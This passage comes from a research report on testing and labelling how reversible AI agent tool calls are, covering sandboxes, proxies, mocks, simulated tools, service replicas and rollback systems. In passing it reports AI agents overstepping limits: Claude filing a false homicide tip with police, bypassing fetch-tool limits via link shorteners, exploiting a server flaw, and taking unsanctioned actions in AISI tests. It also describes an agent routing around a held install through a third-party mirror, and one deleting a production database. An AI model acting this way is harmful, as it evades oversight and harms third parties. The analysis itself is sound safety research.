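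These examples are less of a problem for reversibility labels than for harm labels. A message to the wrong Zhang is as hard to recall as one to the right Zhang, and a report to a compliance office is as hard to recall as a leak. On Waghmare and Sufi's scale, a message that delivers content to an outsider is R4 whether or not it was a good idea, so the tester doesn't need to know why the agent sent it. Whoever uses the label still does, because an agent shouldn't learn to refuse to report fraud just because reports are irreversible.

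The replay also shows how a poor simulation can hide an effect. About a quarter of the responses that the judge considered harmful changed nothing. In a related case, which the judge marked as unclear, a model tried to exclude job candidates who had attended public school or lived in low-income areas. It filtered on `education_type` and `residence_income_level`, but the simulated candidates had neither attribute, so the replay excluded nobody. In a company whose database used those names, the call could have removed every matching candidate. The request made the purpose of the call clear, but an R0 label based on this replay would have described only its effect in the simulation.

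The simulation also made the opposite mistake, recording a deletion when an agent tried to delete a file that didn't exist. Bonás and colleagues state that the replay measures effects under these simplified rules, not whether a response was harmful.

The judge's verdicts are also uncertain. One of the researchers labelled 83 Portuguese responses by hand and agreed with the model judge on whether the response was harmful in 89% of them. Among three model judges from different companies, each pair agreed on 95% to 98% of 607 responses. The two samples aren't directly comparable, because the human-labelled one deliberately included many of the rarer verdicts. Still, models can make the same mistakes, so agreement between several of them doesn't replace checking their labels against people or tests.

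### Judged reversibility labels

Two comparisons by Waghmare and Sufi concern reversibility labels themselves. Both compare one set of judgements with another.

Sufi reviewed tools from the draft registry, and 75 of the 148 ratings matched the registry's. Another 67 were higher and 6 were lower. Sufi set aside two more tools for lack of evidence. In the sample, 31 tools had an R1 label in the registry, but Sufi rated only 2 tools R1 and rated 65 R4.

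The disagreements came partly from different assumptions about who might see a change, who would carry out the recovery, and whether to count possible failures. One disagreement was over whether to count an incidental notification, such as the confirmation email at the fourth company.

The 51% match rate doesn't measure the registry's accuracy, because nobody tested these tools to establish their correct labels. The review also wasn't independent, since Sufi is one of the paper's two authors and approved 139 of the ratings in batches after an AI system had proposed them. Some proposals were wrong. For instance, the AI suggested R0 for a browser search tool because it overlooked an option that saves the output to a file. The sample also included every R1 and R2 tool, so the result wouldn't describe the whole registry even if the review had been perfect.

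The other comparison used the yes-or-no hints that tool authors declare under the Model Context Protocol. Waghmare and Sufi found comparable hints for 481 tools, converted them into classes, and compared these with the registry. The classes matched for 363 tools. Of the other 118, the hints gave a higher class than the registry for 85 and a lower one for 33.

The hints match the registry on 75% of the 481 tools, but most of the matches are tools that only read data. The registry gives R0 to 303 tools, and the hints match on 280 of them. For the 178 tools in the other four classes, where a reversibility label matters most, the hints match on 83, or 47%.

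If agents had to ask permission before any action rated R2 or above, switching from the registry to the hints would add a prompt for 41 tools and remove the prompt for 20 others. The registry labels ten of those 20 as irreversible, while the hints label them as read-only.

This figure doesn't measure accuracy either, because the hint, the registry or both could be wrong. Some mismatches were also inevitable, because the comparison included 13 R2 tools and the conversion rule can't assign R2.

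The classifier also returned the expected class in all 738 checks of its rules. Waghmare and Sufi had derived the expected classes from those same rules, so the checks show that the software follows the rules but are not evidence that the rules, or the labels they produce, are correct.

### Judged labels compared with tested recoveries

The recovery experiments with Git and SQLite allow a small, direct comparison because Waghmare and Sufi's registry already had labels for all six tools.

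| Tool | Registry label | What the tests found when nobody else made later changes |
|---|---|---|
| `git_diff_staged` | R0 | It changed nothing |
| `read_query` | R0 | It changed nothing |
| `git_commit` | R1 | The undo was exact after an ordinary commit, but lost the merge markers after a merge |
| `create_table` | R2 | The undo was exact for an ordinary table, but left an empty internal table with AUTOINCREMENT |
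| `git_reset` | R3 | The undo was exact if the file hadn't changed since staging, but otherwise staged the wrong version |
| `write_query` | R4 | The undo was exact when the tester had saved the old values |

The tests support both R0 labels. For each of the other four tools, the registry's label doesn't fit in at least one tested situation. Three of those labels look too cautious in the easiest case. They aren't necessarily wrong, because the registry labels a tool by its broadest effect, and `write_query` can destroy data that nobody saved. But someone who copied the registry's labels onto individual calls would mark some recoverable updates as irreversible.

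The label for `git_commit` overstates how reversible the action is, which is the more dangerous kind of error. An agent that trusted the R1 label would commit during a merge without asking, expecting an exact undo that the documented command doesn't provide.

Agreement between judges would be weak evidence that a label is correct. Closing a browser tab, for example, is R3 in the registry, and Sufi's review gave it R4. Even if both had given the same label, it would have been wrong for some of the editors and browsers in the tests.

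Results from six hand-picked tools can't show how often judged labels are wrong in general. A better estimate would need a sample of real calls, with enough information about each call's environment and the agent's permissions to judge it fairly. People and models would label the calls without seeing the test results, and a tester would then run a round trip for each one. Waghmare and Sufi recommend part of this for future work: using several independent raters who agree beforehand on which effects count.

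Such a study should report labels that are too low separately from those that are too high, because a label that is too low lets an agent destroy something without asking, while one that is too high adds an unnecessary prompt. It would also need to treat calls with important effects outside the sandbox separately, since the sandbox result can't serve as the correct answer for them.

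## What a sandbox cannot show

Suppose an agent's `send_email` call would send a customer list to the wrong address, and a tester runs the call in a sandbox with no network. The connection fails and no file or table changes, so the state diff is empty. There is nothing to undo, so the round-trip test passes too. A pipeline that relies only on the diff would label the call R0, the class for calls that an agent can make without asking. On a live system, the call would be R4 because it would disclose the list to a stranger.

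This mistake systematically affects calls whose main effect is outside the sandbox, giving them the most permissive label on the scale. A file edit leaves a diff, so a model trained on such labels might learn to be more careful about editing a draft than about sending it. Turning the network on would show the tester that the email goes through, but only by actually sending the list to the stranger.

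Besides the conditions that a round-trip test can check, Waghmare and Sufi require a claim of restoration to have a boundary that excludes irreversible outside effects. The test can't check this condition, because the diff is the same whether or not an effect occurred beyond the observation boundary.

### Running calls with the network off

A blocked call leaves little evidence of what it would have done. When the dependency script in Wu and colleagues' tests read the credentials file `.env` and tried to make an outside connection, Caper recorded three destinations on port 53, with 16 failed attempts at each. Programs normally use port 53 to look up the network address for a domain name, so the script probably failed while looking up its destination, before it tried to send anything. The record shows that the script tried to connect, but not where the data would have gone or how much of the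 file it would have sent.

Ruling out the label R0 whenever the trace contains an attempt to connect outside the sandbox would prevent the worst mistakes. Wu and colleagues take a similar precaution in Caper, instructing its approver not to treat the absence of an observed network effect as proof of safety. However, many ordinary programs check for updates or download packages, and the rule would leave their calls unresolved too.

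A failed connection can also hide local damage. For example, a deployment script might upload the new version of a website and then delete the old version from the disk. Without a network, the script stops at the upload, so the diff is again empty, although the deletion may be the call's most serious effect.

### Running calls with the network on

If the tester turns the network on, labelling can itself cause harm. An Anthropic test in July 2026 showed how this can happen. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the tip form and claimed it might have information about a case.

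Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip, in which Claude said it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene. The page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, open accounts, give personal data, buy things or send anything destructive, but had allowed it to submit forms.

A pipeline for labelling reversibility would generate many calls and run them to see what happens, much as Anthropic did for a different purpose. The tester would also need a list of calls that are too dangerous to run. Writing that list means judging in advance which calls have irreversible effects, which is what the test was supposed to find out.

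Restricting the agent to reading web pages may not be enough either. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its page-fetching tool or exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

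The tester also has to check that a sandbox meant to be closed is actually closed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes evaluations in which Claude was told it had no internet access, although a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of a test in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately left internet access on.

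Resetting a connected sandbox can make an outside effect harder to repair. Yan's sandbox restores its file snapshot whenever a command ends with an error, which worked in all 20 tests of local failures. Yan acknowledges that a snapshot can't "un-send" a request to an email service or a cloud provider. If a script rents a cloud server, saves the server's identifier in a local file, and then fails, restoring the snapshot removes the identifier but leaves the server running. The user then pays for a server that isn't recorded in any local file.

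### Five kinds of outside effect

The hidden consequences differ in what the sandbox records and in which wrong label is likely to follow.

| Outside effect | Example call | What the sandbox records | What could happen on a live system | Likely wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone reads or copies information | Post a confidential price list in a shared channel | A new message, which a delete command removes | A client downloads the list before the deletion | R1 |
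| Money moves | Charge a customer's card | A failed connection, or a charge in a simulated account | The customer pays, perhaps twice, and incurs bank fees | R0 or R1 |
| A remote system changes | Delete a storage volume at a cloud provider | A failed connection | The provider removes the volume and access to its backups | R0 |
| An effect arrives later | Delete a record that a short-lived backup still holds | A successful restore one minute later | The backup expires before anyone notices the mistake | R1 |
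| A person or institution reacts | Submit a false report to the police | A new row in a table, which the tester can delete | An investigator follows it up | R1 |

In each example, the label is too low. A call's worst effect determines its class, so discovering another effect can never lower the class. The class can drop if the tester discovers another copy of the data that provides a new way to recover it.

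### Information that someone has read or copied

Deleting a message restores the channel, but anyone who read the message still knows what it said. A sandbox has no readers, so posting a price list and then deleting it passes the round-trip test exactly. On a live system, the delete command might work just as well, but the call could still fail the condition that no outsider has seen the changed state. An access log might show who opened the list, but not whether they photographed it or told a colleague.

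Credentials cause a similar problem. The owner can replace a leaked password so that the old one stops working, but that doesn't undo whatever the recipient did with it in the meantime or remove data that they copied.

Wu and colleagues' tests show the limits of local recovery on a larger scale. On their benchmark of hidden file damage, YoloFS, the file system that lets an agent revert its changes, reduced the share of tasks that ended in harm from 71.6% with no approver to 35.3%. On SABER, their more varied benchmark, 21.2% of tasks ended in harm with YoloFS, compared with 19.7% with no approver. Wu and colleagues say this is because nobody can recall a credential once it has been sent.

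That explanation probably accounts for only part of the result. About a quarter of SABER's 682 tasks are in its categories for information leaks and outbound network use, while many of the others involve local damage. The increase of 1.5 percentage points is only about ten tasks, with one run per task, so it could easily be chance. YoloFS also ran inside Claude Code, while the agent without approval ran in the benchmark's own software. In these tests, a feature that worked well against file damage gave no measurable protection across a wider range of harms, but this doesn't establish that an undo feature increases harm.

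*L3M* (2026), which describes software for running agents that extend themselves, has a separate class for such cases. It calls an effect "agent-reversible" if the software can restore the agent's state, although people or systems outside it may already have seen the effect. This class fits the deleted price list better than R1 does, because it separates restoring a record from restoring secrecy.

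*L3M* limits how reversible a tool can be declared to be, based on the least reversible effect the tool can have. The declaration can be more cautious than this limit but not less, and the software won't start if any tool breaks the rule. A labeller could treat sandbox results for outward calls similarly, starting with the label a cautious rule assigns and letting a test change it only to a less reversible one.

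### Payments

No money moves when a tester runs a payment in a sandbox. If the network is off, the charge fails and the payment looks like R0. If the sandbox includes a simulated payment service, a refund can restore the starting balance, and a simple before-and-after comparison gives R1. A real refund is compensation, so it supports R2 at best. The simulated account may have no processing fees, exchange rates or overdraft charges, and then the test provides no evidence that the cost is limited.

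Errors are also harder to interpret on a live system. In a sandbox without a network, a charge that returns an error didn't happen, but a live payment service may complete a charge and then lose the connection before confirming it.

Sah and colleagues tested this fault in UndoBench. In their example, an agent renews a subscription for 1,200, receives no confirmation and charges the customer a second time. They compared plain retries with retries that carried an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a server recognise a repeated request and ignore it. They ran each operation below 80 times with each method.

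| Operation | Runs with a duplicate, plain retry | Runs with a duplicate, retry with a key |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription renewal | 60% | 0% |
| Wire transfer | 35% | 0% |
| Database migration | 0% | 0% |
| Five operations on servers with no protection | 100% | 100% |

The idempotency key worked only where the server supported it. In the database migration, retries were safe even without the key because a database rule rejected the second attempt. The reversibility class of a payment call can therefore depend on how someone else's server handles a repeated request, which a sandbox without that server can't show.

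Sah and colleagues also tried keeping a log of changes on the agent's side, with no way to query the remote service. Duplicates occurred in 52% of runs, almost as often as with plain retries. The log recorded that the agent had sent a request, but not whether the server had carried it out. A labeller with only local records would not know that either.

These rates don't show how often real payments go through twice. Sah and colleagues caused the fault deliberately, and their main study used two small language models, with 8 and 3 billion parameters. The results for unprotected servers probably depend less on the model, since every retry that reached such a server after a completed request would repeat that request's effect.

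A lost confirmation also affects tests of compensation. In a sandbox, a tester who makes one charge and one refund will see the expected balance. If the confirmation is lost on a live system, the customer may have been charged twice, for a total of 2,400, and the same refund would leave them 1,200 short. The payment record might show the second charge, but only if the agent or its user knows to look for it.

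### Systems and backups that other people own

The operator of a remote system decides what a call does there, which copies of the data exist and who can restore them. A local test could miss much of this, as Railway's deletion of PocketOS's database shows. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the deletion call also deleted items attached to the storage volume, which made the customer's backups look unavailable in the dashboard.

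Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not a customer has set up backups, and it recovered the database. The customer lost its own means of recovery but the data survived, so the case is only a partial example of a deletion that also removes the backups. A sandbox containing a perfect copy of the database would not have shown the cascade, which made recovery harder, or the offsite copies that Railway could use.

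The permissions of the agent's access token were another hidden fact. Railway offers tokens limited to a single project, but the one the agent found in a file on the user's machine covered the whole account. Replacing it with a dummy token would make the sandbox safer, but a dummy gives no access, so the tester couldn't learn from the test that reading the file had given the agent the power to delete a production database.

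An operator can also make a label out of date without changing anything in the sandbox. Railway (2026) did this when it announced the extension of its 48-hour restore window on 1 May. Abdelwahab adds that the company now delays deleting the backups too.

Restoring a database may not restore copies of its data held elsewhere. Suppose that deleting customer 4812 sends a notice to an outside mailing service, which removes the customer from its own list. Restoring the record might not send a notice. The company's database would then match the snapshot, but the customer would no longer receive mail. A tester who inspected only the database would label the deletion R1. Even a tester who saw the outgoing notice wouldn't know what the mailing service did with it.

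### Effects that arrive later

A round-trip test may take only seconds, while some consequences take days or months to appear. For example, backups expire. According to Railway's *Backups*, the company keeps daily backups for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 days and monthly ones for 89 days. If a customer uses all three schedules and an agent deletes a record, the daily backups that contain the record expire first, then the weekly ones, so the best copy left to restore from is increasingly out of date.

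| Days since the deletion | Newest backup that still contains the record |
|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | A daily backup, made at most 1 day before the deletion |
| 6 to 20 | A weekly backup, made at most 7 days before it |
| 27 to 59 | A monthly backup, made at most 30 days before it |
| 89 or more | None |

The exact changeover dates fall between the rows and depend on when each backup ran. A test that restores the record one minute after deleting it covers only the first row. A label based on that test needs an expiry date, and a user who discovers a mistaken deletion three months later can't rely on the label.

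Railway lets customers restore a backup only into the project and environment it came from. A tester therefore can't practise restoring a production backup in a separate test project. They can make and restore backups of the test project, but those may follow a different schedule from the production backups.

Scheduled jobs have the opposite timing, because the call is easy to undo until the job runs. If an agent adds a job that empties a folder every Sunday, the state diff contains one new line in a settings file. Removing the line restores the earlier state exactly, so the tester labels the call R1. Once the job has run, removing the line doesn't bring the files back. Caper's approver has instructions to look for delayed behaviour, including anything a command sets up to run at a later build or startup. A tester could also move the sandbox's clock forward to trigger a local job, but that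 wouldn't make a remote provider's backup expire.

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes similar delays in agents that keep information between sessions. A false or malicious note can sit unused in an agent's memory and influence an action long after the session in which the agent saved it. Deleting the note may not remove its influence if the agent has already copied its content into a summary. A tester who saves a note and deletes it immediately would see the memory fully restored, because the summary wouldn't exist yet.

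### Reactions by people and institutions

A sandbox cannot show how people would respond to an agent's action, because there are no people in it. In a test copy of the Philadelphia police site, submitting the tip would add a row to a table. Deleting the row would restore the table, so the call would be labelled R1.

On the real site, the tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators. Fortune reports that the police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them in October, more than eleven weeks later, and that they then had to search the tip records to find it. Anthropic notified each government agency involved in the wider set of cases and briefed the White House. The police criticised the delay and pointed out that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families.

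Anthropic described the real-world impact of the cases in its report as minimal, which seems fair for this tip because nobody acted on it. But the agent couldn't have known that the message would end up as spam. If the message had reached a detective, it might have wasted police time or directed suspicion at an innocent person. Waghmare and Sufi's rules label the call R4 regardless of what happened to the message.

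The case also shows why a live test wouldn't solve the problem. Someone who submitted the tip to observe its effects would have seen no reaction for months and might have concluded that false tips are harmless. Another police force could have responded the same day. People react differently, so one outcome is weak evidence about the next, even when the tester can see everything that happened.

Trying to undo a call can also provoke a reaction. A message asking recipients to ignore an earlier email may prompt some of them to open it. A sandbox would show both messages in the outbox, but not how the recipients react.

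### Effects that only the sandbox creates

A sandbox can also make a call look worse than it would be on a user's machine. Commands in a container often run with administrator rights, so a command that deletes a system file might succeed there but fail on a laptop where the agent has an ordinary account. The tester would then give the call too high a class.

The container can change which calls the agent makes. In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5 the documentation for "skills" (packages of instructions for agents) and asked it to install each one in a fresh Linux container. For seven of the skills, the agent tried Homebrew, a package manager common on Macs. In one case the installation failed, and the agent worked out that it was on Linux, then fetched and ran code from the internet. If Homebrew had worked, the agent might not have taken that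 riskier step.

Taneja and Weber call this "a reach the container created rather than revealed". They point out that a container can also do the opposite, by preventing an installation that would have worked on a laptop. With only seven cases, they couldn't tell which effect was more common.

Blocking execution altogether seems to distort the results much more. In an earlier version of the experiment, which blocked execution, only 4 of 54 skills led the agent to attempt an action that Taneja and Weber's rules never allow unattended. In the later version, where permitted commands ran, 23 of 53 did. In a pilot with execution disabled, the agent spent its four turns checking whether its tools worked and never reached the installation, which may explain the lower count. The researchers had also changed how they chose the skills, so blocked execution may not explain the whole difference.

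Even refusing a call can lead the agent to make a different one. In one case, Taneja and Weber's software held an ordinary package installation for review, and the agent then tried to install the same package through a third-party mirror. The software classified this second attempt as running remote code and blocked it. A labeller who collected only the second call could correctly describe it as risky, but would have no sign that the test environment had probably prompted it.

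Software can also behave differently when it detects a test environment, and Wu and colleagues note that an attacker could use this to hide harm. The record of each call collected from a sandbox run should therefore include the errors and refusals that came before it. A labeller can then replay the task in an environment closer to the user's and check whether the agent still makes the same call.

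## Substitutes for the outside world

A tester can test an outward call safely by connecting the agent to a substitute for the real service. The simplest substitute is a program that returns "success" for every request, and the most realistic is a throwaway account on the service itself. With each substitute, the tester can observe some of the facts that a reversibility label depends on but must assume the rest.

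### Who decides that a refund succeeds

Suppose a tester writes a mock, a small program that stands in for a payment service. In the mock, a charge lowers the customer's balance and a refund raises it by the same amount. An agent charges the customer 100, the tester runs the refund, and the balance returns to its original value. The tester records R2 with no remaining cost.

The run could only end this way because whoever wrote the mock had already decided that refunds succeed immediately and in full. The label reflects that person's judgement about refunds, although it looks like an observation and comes with a state diff.

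Real refunds are less reliable. According to *Refund and cancel payments*, a page in the payment company Stripe's documentation, Stripe keeps the processing fee from the original payment, and the customer sees the money about 5 to 10 business days later. A refund can fail, for example because the customer has closed the account. The money can then take up to 30 days to come back to the business, which has to find another way to pay the customer. Customers who paid by bank debit may receive the money twice if they dispute the payment with their bank while the business is refunding it.

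The mock's author could build all of this in. The label would improve, but it would still depend on how the author interpreted Stripe's documentation and how often they set the mock's refunds to fail.

A mock can still provide real observations about software that the mock's author didn't write. For example, a refund request to Stripe has to identify the original payment, so a run against even a crude mock will show whether the agent's software kept the identifier. The record should therefore state whether each fact behind a label came from the software under test or from the substitute.

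### Recording proxies

A recording proxy is a program that intercepts the agent's requests, saves each one in full, and returns a placeholder reply instead of passing the request on. Most programs encrypt their traffic, so the tester also has to install a certificate in the sandbox to let the proxy read it.

A proxy gives much better evidence than switching off the network. When the dependency script in Wu and colleagues' tests failed to connect, the trace couldn't show where the credentials would have gone. A proxy that also answered the script's address lookups would probably have recorded the destination and the data.

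The tester can label some calls from the request alone. If an agent emails a customer list to the wrong address, the proxy records a message to a stranger with the list attached. The tester can then assign R4, assuming only that the mail service would have delivered the message.

A placeholder reply also lets a program continue past the point where it would otherwise stop. If the reply reports a successful upload, the deployment script that stopped without a network will go on to delete the old website. The tester should repeat the run with an error reply, because the script may behave differently when the upload fails.

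Researchers use placeholders for other purposes too. In *Delegated Misalignment* (2026), a study of safety risks in groups of agents, the sandbox answers each tool call with an invented reply in the correct format, and the run continues as if the call had succeeded. This shows which calls agents attempt, but not what the calls would have done.

A more elaborate version uses replies written in advance. *Long-Horizon Plan Execution in Large Tool Spaces through Entropy-Guided Branching* (2026) describes a simulator with a table of expected calls and the outcomes that Claude 3.7 wrote for them. A call that matches nothing in the table gets a default reply that ignores the context. The outcomes come from plans for completing tasks, so an attempt to undo something would probably get the default reply, and the tester would learn nothing about recovery.

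Caper marks each connection in its report as observed, only attempted, or answered by a simulated service. A labeller should keep that mark in the final record, since a simulated reply looks just like a real one once copied into a training example.

### Tools that a language model imagines

The tester can also ask a language model to make up replies as the agent works, instead of preparing them in advance. An early example was ToolEmu (2023). According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), it used GPT-4 to simulate 311 tools in 36 toolkits and cut the time for an evaluation from about 8 hours in a real sandbox to about 15 minutes. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) lists banking, healthcare records and smart-home devices among the areas ToolEmu covered, all of which would be dangerous to test on real systems.

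ToolEmu was designed to find risky behaviour by agents, and human reviewers accepted 68.8% of the failures it found as valid. That is useful for deciding what to investigate, but a reversibility label must be based on what the tool does. Wu and colleagues point out that the emulated effect is what the model expects the call to do, which may differ from what the code does. A label based on the emulated effect is therefore a judged label, like one from a model that reads the call and predicts the class directly.

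*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models correctly predict the effects of a tool call. It gave seven models the complete state of a small simulated system, a tool call and the tool's source code, and asked each to predict the tool's reply and list every change to the state. A program then ran the real code and checked whether the predicted state exactly matched the actual one.

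| Changes the call made | Test cases | Share of cases in which the model predicted the state correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 99% to 100% |
| 1 or 2 | 50 | 22% to 50% |
| 3 to 6 | 200 | 8.5% to 17.5% |
| 7 to 12 | 50 | 4% to 28% |

Each range runs from the worst model to the best. Some models did better on the largest changes than on medium ones. Liu and colleagues attribute this to calls that repeat one simple change many times.

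Many of the predictions listed no changes for calls that had made five or more, so a labeller who trusted them would assign R0 to those calls. The labeller often couldn't detect such mistakes from the reply text. When predictions for calls with three or more changes were wrong, four of the models still produced exactly the right reply 50% to 64% of the time.

The scores probably understate how well models could predict the effects of calls for labelling. The models ran without extended reasoning, and a prediction failed if it got a single timestamp wrong, which hardly matters for recovery. But the models also tended to miss side effects that do matter for recovery, such as the extra notification when an agent marks an invoice as paid. They also had the source code, which a labeller simulating a bank or a cloud provider won't have.

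Simulators are becoming more realistic. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes models built for simulation and scores their output against replies from real tools, including empty results and errors. Simulated replies are already good enough for some purposes. In *Gecko* (2026), a model judged whether agents had completed their tasks. It recognised 96.7% of the successes when the tools were real and 91.3% when they were simulated, and its accuracy on failures didn't change.

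Whether an undo would work is harder to simulate, because it often depends on facts missing from the conversation, such as whether a backup exists. The simulator's instructions may also determine the result in advance. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) prompts the model to return an error if a call is malformed, names an unknown tool or lacks a required parameter, and to produce realistic output if the call is valid. Under rules like these, a correctly written refund call would nearly always succeed, as it did in the hand-written mock.

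### Working replicas of a service

A replica is a program that keeps its own records and follows the same rules as the real service, as far as its builders could establish them. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) replicates parts of four business services: Slack for messaging, Box for files, Linear for project tracking, and Google Calendar. The agent writes code for the real services, and the sandbox redirects its requests to the replicas. A program compares every table in the replicas before and after the agent runs, and any change the task doesn't account for reduces the score to zero.

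The builders worked from public material, such as the services' published data formats and official software kits. They treat a service as a function *f* that takes a request *r* and a state *S*, and returns a new state and a reply. The replica *f̂* has to satisfy

*f*(*r*, *S*) = *f̂*(*r*, *S*)

for every state and for every request in *R*\*, the set of requests that the benchmark's 224 tasks use. Pysklo and colleagues consider a match for all possible requests neither achievable nor necessary. They checked the replicas against the live services, including with unusual requests.

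Within *R*\*, the state diff is good evidence of which records a call changes. It is much weaker evidence about recovery, because the tasks may never require agents to restore a deleted file. A labeller who needs a restore request may have to add it to the replica and decide how long the service keeps deleted files and who can get them back. The label then depends again on the author's judgement.

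Pysklo and colleagues also leave out effects such as notifications, because the agent can't see them and they don't affect the score. This makes sense for a benchmark but not for reversibility labels. Suppose an agent deletes a meeting with twelve guests and then restores it. The replica's calendar looks the same as before, so the call appears to be R1, but on the real service the guests may have received a cancellation and made other plans.

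*MCP-Persona* (2026) shows one way to check a replica more thoroughly. The researchers recorded 50 interactions, half of them failures, with 14 tools from Lark, a workplace app. For each one, they worked out what state the service was in beforehand, loaded that state into their simulated tools and repeated the call. The simulated tools reproduced the structure of the real replies, while a simpler simulator gave generic error messages instead of the server's own error codes.

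The failed interactions are especially useful for labelling, because a replica that never refuses a restore will make too many calls look reversible. A labeller could record real undo attempts, including those the service refused, and require the replica to reproduce their outcomes. The labels would then reflect how the service behaved in the recorded cases, but not later changes to the service. For example, Box added requests for organising files into "hubs" in July 2025, so a replica finished that June would have lacked them.

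### Test modes and dry runs

Some companies provide a substitute for their own service, such as Stripe's sandbox, where an agent or a tester can create customers, payments and refunds. Stripe wrote both the sandbox and the rules for real payments, so the sandbox probably handles requests more like the real service than an outsider's mock would. A tester can learn whether a refund request is valid, whether a payment is at a stage where the agent can still cancel it, and which records change. The stage matters because cancelling a payment before it completes is free, while refunding it later can incur a fee.

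However, no money moves in Stripe's sandbox. Stripe's *Testing use cases* explains that sandbox payments don't go through real banks or card networks, and the tester chooses the result. According to Stripe's *Test your integration*, the card number 4242 4242 4242 4242 simulates a successful Visa charge, and other numbers simulate declines, disputes and refunds. A refund that succeeds in the sandbox therefore reflects the tester's choice of card, even though the reply comes from Stripe. The test can show how an agent responds to a failed refund, but not how often real refunds fail.

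The sandbox omits other consequences too. By default, Stripe doesn't email customers from it, so a test won't show that a real customer would have received a receipt. Sandboxes also don't support one pricing plan, in which fees vary with the card network's costs, so a business on that plan can't use one to find the cost that an R2 label has to state. But a tester can move the sandbox's clock forward to see some delayed effects, such as a subscription that renews a month later.

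A labelling pipeline can't assume that calls in a test mode are isolated. Stripe still supports an older test mode that shares some settings with the live account, so changing a setting in a test may also change it for real customers. Its newer sandboxes keep their settings separate from the live account's. One test can also affect later tests that use the same card, so independent tests should use different cards.

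A dry run is a more limited kind of test mode, in which a tool lists what it would do without doing it. For example, `make -n clean` prints the commands that `make clean` would run. In the workspace where `clean` deletes the source code, this would reveal the deletion if the Makefile contained the delete command, but if the Makefile called a script to delete the code, the dry run would print only the command that starts the script. A dry run can help show which files or records a call would affect, but it can't test recovery, because there is nothing to undo.

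### Real but disposable accounts

The most realistic option is to run the call on the real service from an account that holds nothing of value. For example, a tester could send emails only between addresses they own, or delete a storage volume in a cloud project created for the test.

This method tests the undo on the provider's own software. For example, a deletion test on a throwaway Railway volume should have detected the restore window that Railway added for its API in May 2026, whereas a mock written in April would still reproduce the old behaviour. Pysklo and colleagues consider such changes a disadvantage of live services because they make benchmark results hard to reproduce. For labels, they are a reason to record the test date and repeat the test occasionally.

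The test account has to resemble the real one in the ways that affect recovery. A free plan may lack the backups that paying customers get, and the test should use an access token with the same permissions as the agent's. Even a test on an identical account can't show what the provider's staff would do, which at Railway differed from one customer to the next.

The recipients in the test aren't realistic either. When a tester emails a price list to their own second address, the email is really delivered, but to someone who already knew the prices. An agent with a real connection might also contact someone else, so the tester should use a proxy that blocks every destination except the test accounts.

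Payments remain difficult because a live payment account moves real money. An anonymous test account is a safer compromise. According to Stripe's *Sandboxes*, a coding agent can create a sandbox with working access keys without registering an account. This makes it easy to start each test from scratch, but all the limits of test mode still apply.

### Recording how to undo a remote change

The recovery procedure has to reach the remote system, whichever substitute the tester uses, and the rewind features of agent software generally don't reach it. According to *Rewind sessions for agents*, from Google's Agent Development Kit documentation, rewinding restores the session's own data, and developers are responsible for restoring any external systems. Anthropic's *File checkpointing* likewise lists remote files among the things its rewind feature doesn't track.

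Rewinding can make an agent more likely to repeat an outside effect. Google's software keeps the cancelled requests in a log but leaves them out of what the model reads next. If a user rewinds past a charge, the customer has still paid, but the agent's context no longer shows the charge, so the agent might charge the customer again.

*Planarian*, the system that pairs file snapshots with saved memory, also covers some remote state. It routes the agent's requests to a database through a proxy, which handles each change as follows:

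1. The proxy checks whether it knows how to undo the request. If not, it rejects the request before anything happens.
2. It saves the original values of the rows that the request will change or delete.
3. It runs the request.
4. It records which rows the request affected, so that it can later delete any new ones.
5. It adds the steps for undoing the change to a log.

The second, third and fourth steps form a single transaction, so the database completes either all of them or none. To roll back, the proxy undoes the logged changes from newest to oldest. If an agent changes an invoice from "pending" to "paid" and then to "void", the proxy restores "paid" and then "pending". Undoing the changes in the opposite order would leave the invoice as "paid".

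*Planarian* calls these undo steps compensating actions, but they write the old values back, which is closer to restoration than to compensation such as a refund. The result can therefore support R1 if the other conditions for R1 hold and the deployed agent will also have the proxy.

The system is fast enough for everyday use. It added 1% to the time for nine system-administration tasks and less than 3% for 16 software-building tasks, both using only local snapshots. In the test of remote recovery, which used 50 database tasks, taking a snapshot after each request and rolling back both the sandbox and the database added 3% to the total time. These figures measure only speed, so a labeller would still have to compare the restored database with the original.

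The prototype's main limit is that it supports only SQL database operations. An email or a bank transfer has no old value to write back. When the proxy rejects a request, the call stays unresolved, as it does after any other failed recovery.

*Planarian* also assumes that nobody else changes the data the agent uses, so a rollback could erase a colleague's later edit. Waghmare and Sufi's conditional reverse update avoids this.

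Where a service offers no way to restore the old state, an agent can sometimes compensate through the service's ordinary functions. Yang, Pu and colleagues (*Task-State Governance*, 2026) built a system that operates apps through the screen and can send a cancellation notice after a mistaken message. They classify completed financial settlements and deleted account archives as irreversible, and warn that compensation doesn't guarantee a complete rollback. A sandbox can confirm that the agent sent the notice but not that the recipient read it in time, so an R2 label would rest on the tester's assumption that they did.

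### Choosing a test for each kind of call

| Kind of call | Best available test | What remains unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Send a message or share a file | A recording proxy, with the label based on the content and the recipient | Who reads it, and what they do with it |
| Update a company database | A copy of the database, with the old values saved and written back as in *Planarian* | Who used the changed values, and whether other systems copied them |
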